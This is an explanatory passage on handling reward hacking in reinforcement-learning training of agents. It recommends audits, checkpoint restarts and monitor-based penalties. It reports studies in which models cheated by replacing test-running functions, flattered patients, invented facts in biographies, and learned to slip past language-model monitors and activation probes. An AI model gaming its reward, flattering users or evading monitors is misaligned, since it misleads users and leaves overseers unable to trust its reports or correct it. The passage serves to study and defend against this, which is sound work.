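Bodhwani and colleagues advise repeating the full audit when the judge, the simulated user or the set of candidate agents changes, or when the candidates are nearly equal, rather than on a fixed schedule. Their advice is for developers choosing between finished agents. In reinforcement learning, every update produces a new agent, so following the advice literally would mean auditing constantly. Developers can instead run the planted tasks and reserved checks every 50 or 100 steps, and have people read a new sample whenever those results change or the developers change a model, a tool or the mix of tasks.

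### Respond to a bad audit

The right response depends on why the simulated user approved the failures and whether the agent has already trained on them.

If the simulated user couldn't see that the refund was missing, the developer should give it better evidence, for instance by adding an account page. If it accepted store credit, the developer should add a list of acceptable substitutes to the goal. The developer can test either fix by having the user score saved episodes again. It should now reject the episodes it is known to have wrongly approved and still approve the completed tasks. Passing this test shows only that the old trick no longer works, so the next audit should follow soon after training resumes.

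Discarding affected episodes helps if the agent has not yet trained on them. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating solution before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, even though the loophole was still open. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other method they tried. However, they had an exact check for cheating. In the booking experiment, where a language model did the filtering, the agent switched from making false claims to steering users away from booking.

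Discarding episodes can't undo earlier updates, and the effects of those updates can spread to other tasks. After training on the puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also cheated more often on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The share of its passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

Continuing to train with a repaired reward may correct the behaviour only slowly. Suppose the agent makes a false claim in 95% of its failures. In a group of eight failed attempts, the chance that none is honest is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. All eight then earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the group. Training could instead restart from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent that still produces honest attempts for the reward to reinforce. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test restarting, so the case for it rests on this arithmetic.

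The developer should go back to the last checkpoint from before the trouble began, which may be well before the alarm. In the table, that checkpoint is step 100, because the false-approval rate was already rising at step 200. The developer has to make the repair before restarting training from there, or the agent will probably learn the same trick again.

### Put a monitor into the reward only with care

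After a bad audit, a developer may want to subtract points whenever a detector flags a false claim. A detector used this way is called a monitor, and it becomes another judge the agent has to satisfy. The penalty may reduce bad behaviour or hide it, depending largely on whether the agent can learn which cases the monitor misses.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, the model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in every run.

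One kind of monitor was a larger language model that read the answer. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activations. Both were accurate before training, but in most runs the model still learned to cheat despite a penalty from either one.

Wong and colleagues then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With 90% accuracy and a 3-point penalty, cheating earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points, less than the roughly 1.25 points an honest attempt earns. But a real monitor's errors follow patterns, and an agent that learns to produce only the cheating answers the monitor misses keeps the full 3.5 points.

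Some of the patterns were simple. With the language-model monitor, the share of cheating answers that had an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. But such features correlated only weakly with the monitor's mistakes, so they explain little of the evasion. Accuracy on the agent's answers fell by 43% for the monitor and by about 30% to 34% for three other language models that played no part in training. This is another reason to reserve a check that isn't a language model.

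| Intervention | Effect on cheating | Sign of hiding or other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with exact detection (Khalifa and colleagues) | Fell below 20% | None found; real success recovered |
| Penalty from a probe | Continued in most runs | Activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores |
| Penalty from a probe trained on cheating in earlier runs | Largely suppressed | Activations still shifted in runs with new seeds |
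| Light or infrequent penalty | Continued | Little need to hide |
| Double-weight penalty proportional to the monitor's score | Often suppressed | 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers |
| Dropping answers flagged by a probe | Continued through answers the probe missed | No shift in activations |

The third row shows why a fall in visible cheating isn't enough evidence that a penalty has worked. The agents in that row mostly stopped cheating, but their activations changed in a way that would make later cheating harder for the probe to detect.

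In *Countdown-Code*, a program could detect cheating exactly, because cheating required editing a file and the program could compare that file with the original. Even a penalty of 0.25, which left a cheating answer with a reward of 0.75, brought cheating below 20%. Instructions not to tamper with the tests cut cheating faster, but the stricter version also reduced the share of puzzles solved to zero.

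Wong and colleagues' medical environment is closer to customer service. Patients suggested a diagnosis in their questions, and it was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. A basic probe penalty didn't reduce this flattery. Flagging more answers, using easier questions, and dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them together reduced it by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the bonus for agreeing with patients. With a language-model monitor, the first two changes and a stronger monitor reduced flattery by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

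The same approach didn't work everywhere. In an environment where the model wrote short biographies and could earn more reward by inventing facts, the improved language-model monitor cut the rate of such answers by 86.2 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the inventions in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

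Easier tasks reduced cheating even without a monitor. When the coding model could solve 49% of the problems at the start instead of 20%, the share of runs that learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating appeared about 70 steps later on average.

In the kettle example, a program can check exactly whether the payment record contains a refund, but a language model usually has to judge whether the agent claimed to have made one. An agent trained with the penalty may therefore learn to imply a refund without stating it. Before relying on the penalty, the developer should have people check the planted failures that the monitor did not flag for sentences that would lead a customer to expect the money.
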